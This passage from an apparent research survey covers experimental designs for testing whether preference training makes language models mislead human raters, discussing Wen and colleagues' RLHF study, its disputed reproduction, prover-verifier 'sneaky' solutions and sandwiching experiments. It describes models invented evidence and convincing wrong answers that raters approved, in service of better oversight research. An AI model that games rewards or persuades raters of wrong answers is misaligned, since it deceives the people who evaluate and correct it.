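People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. A greater tendency to approve items can explain much of the effect, and that tendency makes sense for a rater trying to make as few mistakes as possible.

Suppose a rater has a sensitivity of 2 and half the outputs are wrong. The rater's best strategy misses 16% of the wrong outputs and rejects 16% of the right ones. If only a tenth of the outputs are wrong, the best strategy is to approve more readily, which misses 54% of the wrong outputs but rejects only 2% of the right ones. The rater then misjudges 7% of all outputs instead of 16%.

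A test in which half the outputs contain planted errors can therefore make raters seem much more vigilant than they are at work. In *EduPanel*, about a quarter of the ratings that experts checked were wrong, so its 44% may not apply where errors are rare. Researchers can match the total share of flawed outputs, planted and natural, to the share in ordinary work, but this can require many outputs. If 2% of outputs have planted errors, a study needs 2,000 outputs to include 40 such cases. Researchers can use fewer outputs by giving different groups of raters different shares of flawed outputs and measuring how quickly detection falls as errors become rarer.

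The prevalence effect can also look like exploitation. If training makes a model more accurate, raters who review only its outputs see fewer errors and may become less watchful. They will then approve a larger share of the remaining errors, even if those errors are no harder to find. Mixing outputs from before and after training prevents this, as it does with fatigue.

### From vulnerability to exploitation

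Planted errors measure how vulnerable raters are to particular flaws. A low detection rate shows that a model could win approval with such flaws, but the model may never produce them. A high detection rate doesn't rule out exploitation either, because even if raters catch 90% of planted errors, training can still push a model towards errors like the 10% they miss.

Researchers can compare the planted errors that raters miss with the errors the model makes on its own. Suppose raters catch most planted arithmetic mistakes but few invented quotations. If experts then find that preference training made the model's arithmetic mistakes rarer and its invented quotations more common, that would be evidence of exploitation, because the model's errors shifted toward the kind that raters tend to miss. This comparison requires outputs from before and after training.

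## Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can test whether training pushed a model towards errors that people miss by having raters judge outputs from two checkpoints (copies of the model saved before and after training). The design must ensure that any difference in the verdicts comes from the outputs, not from the questions, the raters or the order of the work.

### The core design

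Both checkpoints answer the same questions under the same instructions, and an answer key or a panel of experts supplies the reference labels. Raters judge whether each output is correct without knowing which checkpoint produced it. A rater who meets a question twice may remember the passage or the bug, so nobody sees a question more than once. With 250 questions, researchers can divide the raters into two groups at random:

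| | Group A judges | Group B judges |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1–125 | Outputs from before training | Outputs from after training |
| Questions 126–250 | Outputs from after training | Outputs from before training |

Each group judges both checkpoints, so an unusually lenient group raises approval for both. Together, the groups judge both checkpoints on every question, so neither checkpoint gets easier questions. Within each group, the two checkpoints' outputs appear in random order.

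If the task has an answer key, researchers can measure correctness on every question, not just the 250 that raters see. This gives a more precise figure to compare with the change in approval.

### Checking the blinding

As in GDPval, removing a model's name from its outputs doesn't hide its style. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to write correct solutions to maths problems in a "helpful" role and convincing wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. By the end of the first round of training, a very small classifier could tell the two roles' solutions apart almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance. A classifier that small probably relies on surface features, which raters may notice too.

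To test the blinding, researchers can ask raters, as well as experts, to guess which model produced each output in a sample. They should do this at the end of the study, because asking earlier would make raters think about the source while they are still judging. Raters who guess at random on 200 outputs will usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time, so a higher score suggests that style revealed the source.

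Raters can also score high without recognising either version's outputs, if they assume that training improves a model and so credit the trained version with the outputs they approved. Many of these guesses will be right if training did raise approval. Researchers can reduce this problem by having a separate group guess which version produced each output without judging correctness.

Rewriting all outputs in one style would restore the blinding, but it could also remove the confident tone or invented detail that wins approval. A better option is to measure how much knowing the source affects approval. Researchers can randomly label some outputs "older model" or "newer model" and tell the raters afterwards that the labels were random. If the labels barely change approval, imperfect blinding can't account for much of the result.

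Giving raters feedback can also undermine blinding. A rater who learns after each verdict whether it was right may work out that answers in one style are often wrong. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this by not telling raters how they had done.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues used this design on two tasks, with about 150 hours of human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues argue that the training setup had serious faults. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their objection concerns why the trained models misled people, not whether they did.

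Both starting models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which was small even in 2024. For the reading questions from QuALITY, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 sample answers with arguments, then trained two versions of it further, each with a different reward model. They trained the task-specific reward model on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies.

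Deepseek-Coder-7B received a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each programming puzzle from APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. The full set of hidden tests, which measured true correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

Thirty-five people from the freelance platform Upwork judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The researchers assigned questions at random without repeats, and raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an output.

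Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, raters who claimed to be certain earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while those who answered "unsure" earned $2. A rater who was only guessing would therefore average $5 by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability.

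| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters' overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three comparisons. After training with the task-specific reward, raters were less accurate than random guessing.

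#### Where the extra approvals went

These figures also show roughly how many of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. Approvals consist of right and wrong outputs that raters approve, while rating errors consist of wrong outputs that they approve and right ones that they reject. If correctness stays the same, then

change in wrong outputs approved = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

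change in right outputs approved = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2

For every 100 outputs, this gives:

| | Wrong outputs approved | Right outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +11 | −5 |
| Reading, general reward | +8 | +1 |
| Programming | +14 | 0 |

Each estimate would shift by half a point for every one-point change in correctness. Nearly all the extra approvals therefore went to wrong outputs. If raters had only become more lenient, they would also have approved more right outputs, so the results suggest that they became less able to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

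#### Checks on the raters

A few easily misled raters could have produced these averages, so Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two versions of the model. The error rate rose for 71% of raters in the reading comparison with the task-specific reward, 76% in the one with the general reward, and 90% in programming. The average rise is unlikely to be due to chance in the two reading comparisons (p = 0.003 for each), but the evidence is borderline for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten raters.

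Raters might also have put less effort into the trained model's outputs. Programming raters spent slightly longer on these outputs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. Reading raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, so we can't tell from their times whether they tried equally hard.

#### How the questions were sampled

For each task, Wen and colleagues drew 200 questions that both versions got right or both got wrong, balanced between the two kinds, and 50 that only one version got right. About 100 of the 250 were therefore questions that both versions got wrong, probably more than a simple random sample would have included.

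To estimate overall rates, they reweighted the verdicts to match the full set of questions. If only one version is right on half of all questions, for example, each of the 50 questions counts four times as much as each of the 200, so the overall approval rate depends heavily on those 50.

### Restricting the comparison to shared errors

Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, because the overall rate can rise just from a change in the mix of errors. Suppose raters approve 10% of glaring errors and 50% of subtle ones, and the starting model makes 20 of each. Its false positive rate is 30%. If training removes all the glaring errors, the rate rises to 50% even though no answer has become more persuasive. On the 20 questions that both versions get wrong, the rate is 50% both before and after training.

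This restriction selects hard questions, so the rate doesn't describe the model's errors in general. It also leaves out questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Exploitation could occur there too, if training led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one that raters preferred. So a study should report approval separately for each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers before and after training.

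The set of questions depends on what training changed, so two training methods produce different sets. A method that fixes many errors leaves only the hardest questions, and raters may be easier to fool on those. Researchers who compare several trained models should use the questions that the starting model and all the trained models got wrong.

Chance also affects which questions qualify, because a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Kirchner and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem and looked for one right and one wrong solution from each version of the model. Sampling this many solutions lets researchers compare wrong solutions on many more problems, but a mistake that appears once in 128 attempts is weak evidence of a model's usual errors. Researchers can report results separately for rare and common errors.

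Two wrong outputs may also be wrong to different degrees. In the reading task, both versions argue for the same wrong option, because there is only one. In programming, one program may fail every hidden test while another fails only a few. Wen and colleagues give test results for four pairs of wrong programs in which raters caught the starting model's program but approved the trained model's. The trained model's program passed more hidden tests in two pairs and fewer in the other two, including one pair where it passed 26.8% and the starting model's passed 58.3%. The average share of hidden tests that each model's wrong programs passed across a whole study would show whether those programs had become better or only harder to catch.

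### Weak starting models

If the starting model writes badly, its wrong answers may be obviously wrong. Training that only makes it more fluent will then raise the false positive rate and look as if it taught the model to deceive. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's was more believable. In one case, the trained model invented statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

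If fluency were the whole explanation, right answers should have gained approval too, but they gained little or none. This doesn't rule out that explanation, because a rater can find support for a right answer in the passage even if the model argues badly, so better writing may help wrong answers more.

The programming results are harder to attribute to clearer writing. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests instead of reading the code. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed a rater's first test, while the trained model's could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the common mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

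To reduce the problem, researchers can start with a model that already writes fluently. They can also have an editor fix grammatical errors and contradictions in the starting model's wrong answers without changing the conclusions. If raters approve these edited answers as often as the trained model's wrong answers, fluency can explain the rise in approval.

### Training a control on true correctness

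If researchers compare the trained model only with the starting model, they can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. They can separate the two by training a second copy of the starting model for the same length of time and rewarding it for correct answers. This reward must come from the answer keys to the training questions, never from the keys to the questions whose answers raters will judge.

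Wen and colleagues trained such controls for both tasks. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing all of a puzzle's tests. Raters judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong outputs more convincing.

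The reading control is weaker evidence than the programming control. Its reward ignored the argument, so training did not encourage the model to argue well, and raters often chose "unsure", which the study counts as a rejection. The control may therefore have fooled fewer people because it argued poorly, not because its reward was accurate. In programming, the tests covered the whole output, and raters became more confident, with their confidence matching their accuracy more closely. For reading, experts with the full passage and plenty of time could provide a fairer reward by scoring both the choice and the argument.

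Wen and colleagues don't state whether they trained the controls for as long as the other models. A control with less training would have changed less, which could make the reward it was trained on look safer than it is. A study should match the number of training steps across models and report how far each one drifted from the starting model.

Another useful control is a model trained on a reward that is wrong as often as the raters are, but at random. If only the model trained on real ratings misleads people, the pattern of the raters' mistakes matters, not just their number. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) uses a similar control, but language models, not people, supplied the verdicts for training. The researchers trained the control models on random rejections and matched how often they declined to answer.

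That study also shows why researchers should count right answers as well as wrong ones. At the default setting, the judges' mistaken approvals taught the models 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. A stricter setting cut this to about one, but the models then withheld 20 to 44 correct answers per 100 new questions.

### Following several checkpoints

A series of checkpoints can show whether raters' errors grow steadily during training or jump at one point. Exploitation would usually produce a steady rise alongside the reward, while a sudden jump may have a technical cause. In the maths study, for example, the model's accuracy dropped sharply after 8,000 training steps because its solutions had reached the maximum length. Researchers should choose the checkpoints before they see any ratings, so they can't pick the one with the largest effect.

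Kirchner and colleagues collected raters' verdicts at three points while training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Raters had 45 seconds to judge whether a whole solution was sound. At the start they could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones, but they were slower and less accurate after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. The decline was greatest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. OpenAI's *prover verifier games improve legibility* reports that raters made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Late in training, the model solved each problem in several ways, and its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

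Training didn't reward the model for confusing raters, so this was not exploitation. Raters can therefore become worse at judging a model for reasons unrelated to approval. A control trained on correctness can also become harder to judge, so researchers shouldn't assume that its outputs are as clear as the starting model's.

In the main rating study, 75 raters gave 15,983 verdicts. Each rater saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each checkpoint, so a change in the model's accuracy couldn't affect how often raters saw errors. The researchers excluded problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third of those in each round. They limited each rater to four hours of work to reduce learning and fatigue.

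In an earlier pilot, ten raters judged solutions from successive rounds of training in order, over a month. Practice could have made the later solutions seem easier to judge than they were, and fatigue could have made them seem harder. The researchers acknowledge this flaw. Mixing solutions from all rounds in random order from the first day would have avoided it.

The pilot included a model trained only to convince a small verifier, a language model that scores solutions for correctness. Training a model this way resembles preference training more closely than rewarding it for right answers does. Raters' accuracy didn't change significantly across the three rounds, but with so few raters and a fixed order, this is weak evidence that such training is harmless. Sneaky solutions became harder for raters to judge, but this was intended sophistry, because the training had rewarded the model for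 deceiving the verifier.

In the main study, the helpful role showed the opposite trend. The researchers rewarded it for solutions that were both correct and convincing to the verifier, and raters became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and more often correct, though less often than those of the model trained only on correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes avoiding this loss of accuracy by training a separate "translator" model to make finished solutions easier to check. Rating studies could use such a translator to vary the presentation while keeping the answer fixed.

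### Newer models and real raters

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 combine newer models, real raters, reference labels and a comparison before and after training, though several have some of these. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), 20 people compared anonymous explanations from the model before and after training, shown in random order, and chose the trained model's 61.5% of the time. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blinded comparison on 150 prompts with three non-expert annotators. Both studies recorded which output people preferred, not whether it was correct, so a false positive rate can't be calculated from either.

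*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) includes human labels for correctness, but uses them to test automatic judges. The sample contained 100 short factual answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. Most judges agreed with the human labels more often on the answers produced after training, and none accepted an answer that the annotators had labeled wrong. Training can therefore make outputs easier to judge. However, the judges were given the correct answer, so a persuasive wrong answer was unlikely to fool them.

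*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three persuasion experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, who gave their political opinions before and after a conversation with a model. In some conversations, a reward model trained to predict changes of opinion chose each reply from at least 12 candidates. With two open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The researchers deliberately selected for persuasion, and participants never judged whether an answer was correct, so the result doesn't show what ordinary preference training does to raters.

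The project also compared two releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 release was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed in training, so preference training may or may not have caused these differences.

The inaccurate claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. Persuasive models made more factual claims of every kind, and when the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness didn't increase significantly. A rater with three minutes can check only a few claims, so a long list of them could win approval even if none were deliberately false. Researchers could test this by counting the claims in each wrong output and checking whether approval rises with the number of claims, both before and after training.

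## Checking the training run for faults

A rating study can be sound even if mistakes in the training code shaped the outputs that raters judged. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters approved more wrong outputs after training. Chandna and colleagues reran part of that experiment and found several such mistakes. Chandna and colleagues' longer post, *is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. Researchers still build on the original result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), for example, treats it as the closest precedent for its study of invented references.

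### What the reproduction found

Chandna and colleagues set out to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model and got the original pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models also gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of answers. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting checkpoint they released already answered "B" 88.5% of the time. A model that nearly always picks the same letter does about as well on two-option questions as one that guesses.

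The likely cause was in the code that prepared the stories. QuALITY's stories average about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model received only the first 482. Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096 tokens, so the researchers had to shorten many stories, but not nearly this much.

To measure the damage, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened story, the question and both options. They asked whether the shortened story contained enough to settle the answer. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set did not, and 86.4% of those in the validation set, which researchers keep aside for testing. Nobody checked these judgements against human ones, although GPT-4o did choose the right answer from the full story at least 92% of the time. If the model answered every answerable training question correctly and guessed on the rest, its expected accuracy would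 be

0.114 + 0.886 × 0.5 = 56%

Correctness therefore had little room to rise, whatever the reward.

The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but not the story, so they couldn't distinguish invented quotations from real ones. A model that couldn't work out the answer could still earn reward by making its guess sound well supported.

The programming task had milder problems. The training code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected about 30% or 35% of them (the post gives both figures). Programs also had to fit into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters struggle to read. But correct programs still earned the reward, which came from running tests. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the training for this task, and they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

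### The corrected run

Most of the stories are too long for Llama 2 to process in full, so Chandna and colleagues switched to Llama-3.1-8B and gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They also had the language model reason step by step before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards as the original model had. They gave the reward model new instructions to score correct answers highest and to treat quotations that didn't match the story as unreliable. In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories as in the original experiment.

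| Run | What the language model saw | What the reward model saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, Llama-2-7B | First 482 tokens | No story | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
| New setup, Llama-3.1-8B | Full story | Full story | Reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |
| New setup with the cuts restored | Shortened story | No story | Accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern did not return |

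The two runs with Llama-3.1-8B differed only in access to the story, so this access explains most of the gain in accuracy. It doesn't fully explain the original pattern. Chandna and colleagues write that the missing information was entirely responsible for that pattern, but if it were, the pattern should have returned with the cuts. The new model, the new instructions or chance must also have played a part, and no run separates their effects.

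Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while reward rises. The absence of that pattern may matter less than it seems, because accuracy in the original experiment fell only from about 52% to 50%. If reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the model is still earning more reward without doing better work.

The reproduction was also limited to one of the three original settings, partly because each run with full stories took eight expensive processors about three days. It used no human raters either. The corrected model got fewer questions wrong than the starting model, but it still got 28% wrong, and raters might have found those wrong answers more convincing than the starting model's.

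The gain of 23 points may also overstate the benefit of preference training. Even with the full story, the new starting model did no better than guessing, which Chandna and colleagues attribute mainly to limited preparatory training. Their training curves start even lower, at 36%, and some early answers ran out of space before reaching a choice. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to finish an answer in the right format. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a similar problem in seven papers on reinforcement learning and reasoning. Their reported gains disappeared when researchers tried to replicate them, because the papers had understated the starting models' scores.

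### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues reply that they intended the reward to be flawed but did not intend the deception, and they accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line between the two. They describe their work as a model organism, a model that researchers build to show a particular failure so that they can study it.

They also argue that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, including TRLX, the library they used. They say the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others can't. A later paper, *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for reasoning models, also calls a maximum output length typical, but warns that penalising answers for exceeding it can seriously disrupt training. Shortening the story differs from limiting the output because it removes the information needed to answer the question.

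Wen and colleagues say they hid the story from the reward model to imitate hurried raters, who can't check a long article for every answer. This is reasonable to study, and Lang and colleagues' proof covers raters with a partial view. However, the proof assumes that the model in training sees everything, so it supports hiding the story from the reward model but not from the language model.

An experiment can hide the story from the judge but not from the model. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to argue for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. The model could read the full QuALITY story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the quotations the model selected. Training raised the share of arguments the judge accepted from 36% to 50%, but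 the judge became no more accurate, so its acceptance rate must have risen by about 14 points for both right and wrong answers. A model can thus become more persuasive without making the judge more accurate, even when the model has all the information. But this model couldn't choose its side, so it couldn't win by picking the right answer, and no human judged its arguments after training.

Wen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which judges also lacked the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges who could read quotations from the story were correct 74% of the time when one person argued for an assigned answer, and 84% of the time when two people argued for opposite answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), software marked whether each quotation was genuine, but AI judges trusted unverified quotations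 as much as verified ones until the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions. The reward models in the disputed experiment had no such check on quotations.

The reward models also had less access to the story than a hurried rater, since they could not look up quotations in it as the raters in the human study could. A reward model that received a few relevant paragraphs would have imitated such a rater more closely.

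Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these restrictions, but an appendix in Wen and colleagues does list the reward model's inputs without the story. The same appendix also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model was given the story's opening, so readers could easily have assumed that the reward model's list was abbreviated too. The main text calls the training pipeline "standard" and doesn't describe it as a model organism.

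### Which claims survive

The finding that the trained models' outputs misled these raters still stands, because a fault in training can't change what they approved.

The evidence that ordinary preference training causes models to mislead raters is much weaker, especially for the reading task. There, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, whereas a developer would normally try to give both enough information. The programming result is better evidence, because the model could earn its reward with a correct program. The control trained on all the tests misled raters less, so if it had the same length limits, those limits alone can't explain the effect. But this result supports the claim only if the two simplest tests are a fair imitation of human feedback.

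How much a properly trained model would mislead people is unknown, and Wen and colleagues' figures shouldn't be used to estimate it. Chandna and colleagues think the faults inflated the effect. This is plausible for the reading task, but confirming it would require people to rate outputs from a corrected run. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the underlying risk, and they say that models trained on user feedback have already misled people in deployed products.

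### A checklist for training runs

Researchers can look for most of these faults before they pay any raters.

| Check | Symptom of a fault |
|---|---|
| Can the model see enough to answer? | Accuracy stays near chance, and removing the source text hardly changes it |
| Can the reward model see enough to judge? | Scores hardly change when an output is paired with the wrong source text |
| Does the starting model answer at random or always alike? | One option dominates, or accuracy is no better than guessing |
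| Does training on the true reward improve accuracy? | Accuracy stays flat, or levels off far below what a model with full information achieves |
| Does the software cut inputs or outputs? | Prompts lack their last line, or many outputs stop exactly at the limit |
| Are the code and data public? | Outsiders can't reconstruct what each model saw |

Researchers can find truncated inputs by adding a marker to the end of every prompt and checking whether it is still there after processing, as Chandna and colleagues did for the programming problems. A language model can then judge whether the remaining text is sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro did this accurately on 115 labelled examples. Researchers should still check a sample by hand, because a text can be too short to prove an answer but contain enough hints to make it likely.

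A reward model may not use the source text it is given. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from the input of reward models that score mathematical solutions, and the scores changed little. When one of these reward models chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. One reason may be that solutions often repeat the important details of the question. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed the scores more, so swapping the question is probably a more revealing test than removing it. For a reading task, researchers can score the same outputs with the right story, with no story and with a different story.

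If a starting model seems to favour one option, the software that extracts its answers may be at fault. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scoring program that took the last option mentioned in a response as the model's answer. A model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong could be marked wrong. This mistake alone produced a false gain of 29.8 percentage points for one trained model. Reading a few dozen responses alongside their extracted answers would reveal this kind of fault. Researchers should also shuffle the order of the options and check whether the model's choices follow the options' content or their letters.

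Training on the true reward tests whether the learning algorithm works. Wen and colleagues saw accuracy improve in their control runs and took this as evidence that their implementation was correct. But this control bypasses the reward model, so it can't show whether the reward model received the story. Researchers can also overlook truncated inputs, because a rise from 50% to 56% looks like success unless they know that a model given the full story can reach 72%. They should estimate the achievable accuracy first, for instance by testing a strong model on the complete inputs.

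Researchers need to monitor the effects of output length limits throughout training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that leaving overlong answers out of training helped when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000 and hurt at 32,000. Leaving them out can also hide how many answers are unfinished. *EasyPPO* (2026), which studied the reinforcement learning algorithm that Wen and colleagues used, found that excluding overlong answers raised the reward among finished answers, but eventually almost every answer exceeded the limit and overall reward stayed low. Researchers should therefore report the share of unfinished outputs and the reward for all outputs, including unfinished ones.

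Chandna and colleagues could find the cuts only because Wen and colleagues had published their code and a starting checkpoint. The release was incomplete, so Chandna and colleagues had to rewrite the preparatory training for the programming task from descriptions. The trained programming model is public as *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, so other researchers can have new raters judge its programs without repeating the training. Future studies should also publish the exact text that the language model and the reward model received after all processing, because the original dataset doesn't show what the software removed.

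## Testing non-experts on questions experts can answer

When a model knows more than its raters, they may be unable to recognise a wrong answer even if they read it carefully. Sandwiching tests non-experts in this situation, using tasks where experts can still check the result. It is called sandwiching because the model knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts.

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the method, using health advice as an example. GPT-3 had been trained on a lot of medical text and could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. In a sandwiching experiment, people without medical training try to get reliable advice from such a model, and doctors score the advice only at the end. Cotra wants the experts not to help train the model or supply data for it. Otherwise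 their knowledge could explain a success, and nobody could supply that knowledge for a model that surpassed every expert.

### Separating help from deference

Someone who accepts everything a model says will be right as often as the model. For example, if a model gets 75 of 100 two-option questions right, someone who accepts all its answers will also get 75 right. To test whether people do more than accept the model's answers, researchers can compare the model alone, people without it, people with it, and experts, and split the results by whether the model was right.

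| | Accuracy where the model is right | Accuracy where the model is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| People without the model | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| People who mostly defer to the model | 96% | 12% | 75% |
| People who check the model | 88% | 36% | 75% |
| Experts | 95% | 95% | 95% |

People who defer and people who check have the same overall accuracy, 20 points above people without the model. But those who defer accept 88% of the model's wrong answers, while those who check accept 64%. People without the model pick the wrong option on 45% of these questions, so the model's influence accounts for 43 points of the 88% and 19 points of the 64%. The experts' score shows how much room for improvement remains. It should come from experts who did not write the answer key, because those who did would score 100% by definition.

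### The first experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment. Scalable oversight means supervising models in ways that still work when the models outperform their supervisors. The team at Anthropic simplified Cotra's design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an answer key instead of experts.

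The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant trained with RLHF. One task used four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other used QuALITY with a five-minute limit per question, so people who could have answered correctly after reading the whole story served as non-experts. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 others without it.

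| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined answer of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did about ten points better than the model's best result on each task, but they were overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the four participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, yet only 81% of these answers were right.

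These figures come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each, but left out one from each group who had scored 84% or 89% without help, outperforming the model. The design requires participants who know less than the model, but leaving out the best ones makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Unlike raters in real work, participants also learned the right answer after each question. This probably mattered little, because their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves.

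### Knowing the answer or checking the model

Participants said it helped to cross-examine the model, for instance by resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*, they found that longer conversations went with worse answers on MMLU, which may be evidence against cross-examination explaining the participants' success. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

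This suggests that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could have taken them. Suppose they knew a share k of the answers and guessed among four options otherwise. Their unaided accuracy of 57.2% then gives

k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.572, so k = 0.43

If they had deferred on the other 57% of questions, and the model was as accurate on those as on the whole set, they would have scored

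0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 76%

Participants actually scored 75.4% on MMLU, which they could have done without any skill at spotting the model's mistakes. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%. On QuALITY, participants often asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy.

The transcripts alone can't show whether participants relied on their own knowledge, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even among people who check carefully. If they did, their advantage would shrink as models learned the facts that people know.

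### When the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, still below the model's 75%.

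Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies they were right in about 82% of the other cases. The 38% overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the right answer during the chat, although it had chosen the wrong one earlier. Participants found contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from them in only 40 cases. A study that splits results by whether the model was right should therefore show everyone the same saved answer.

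The main experiment tested 106 non-expert freelancers from Upwork, a number the researchers chose by simulation, on 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. GPT-4's saved answers, each with an argument, were right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For each question, participants estimated the probability of each option before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. They could not use other AI tools. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

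Average accuracy was 0.73 with this guidance and 0.74 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Anyone who had accepted every answer without research would have scored 0.75. The guidance was of mixed quality, as experts thought only 39% of the research questions for the model's wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

#### Confidence after research

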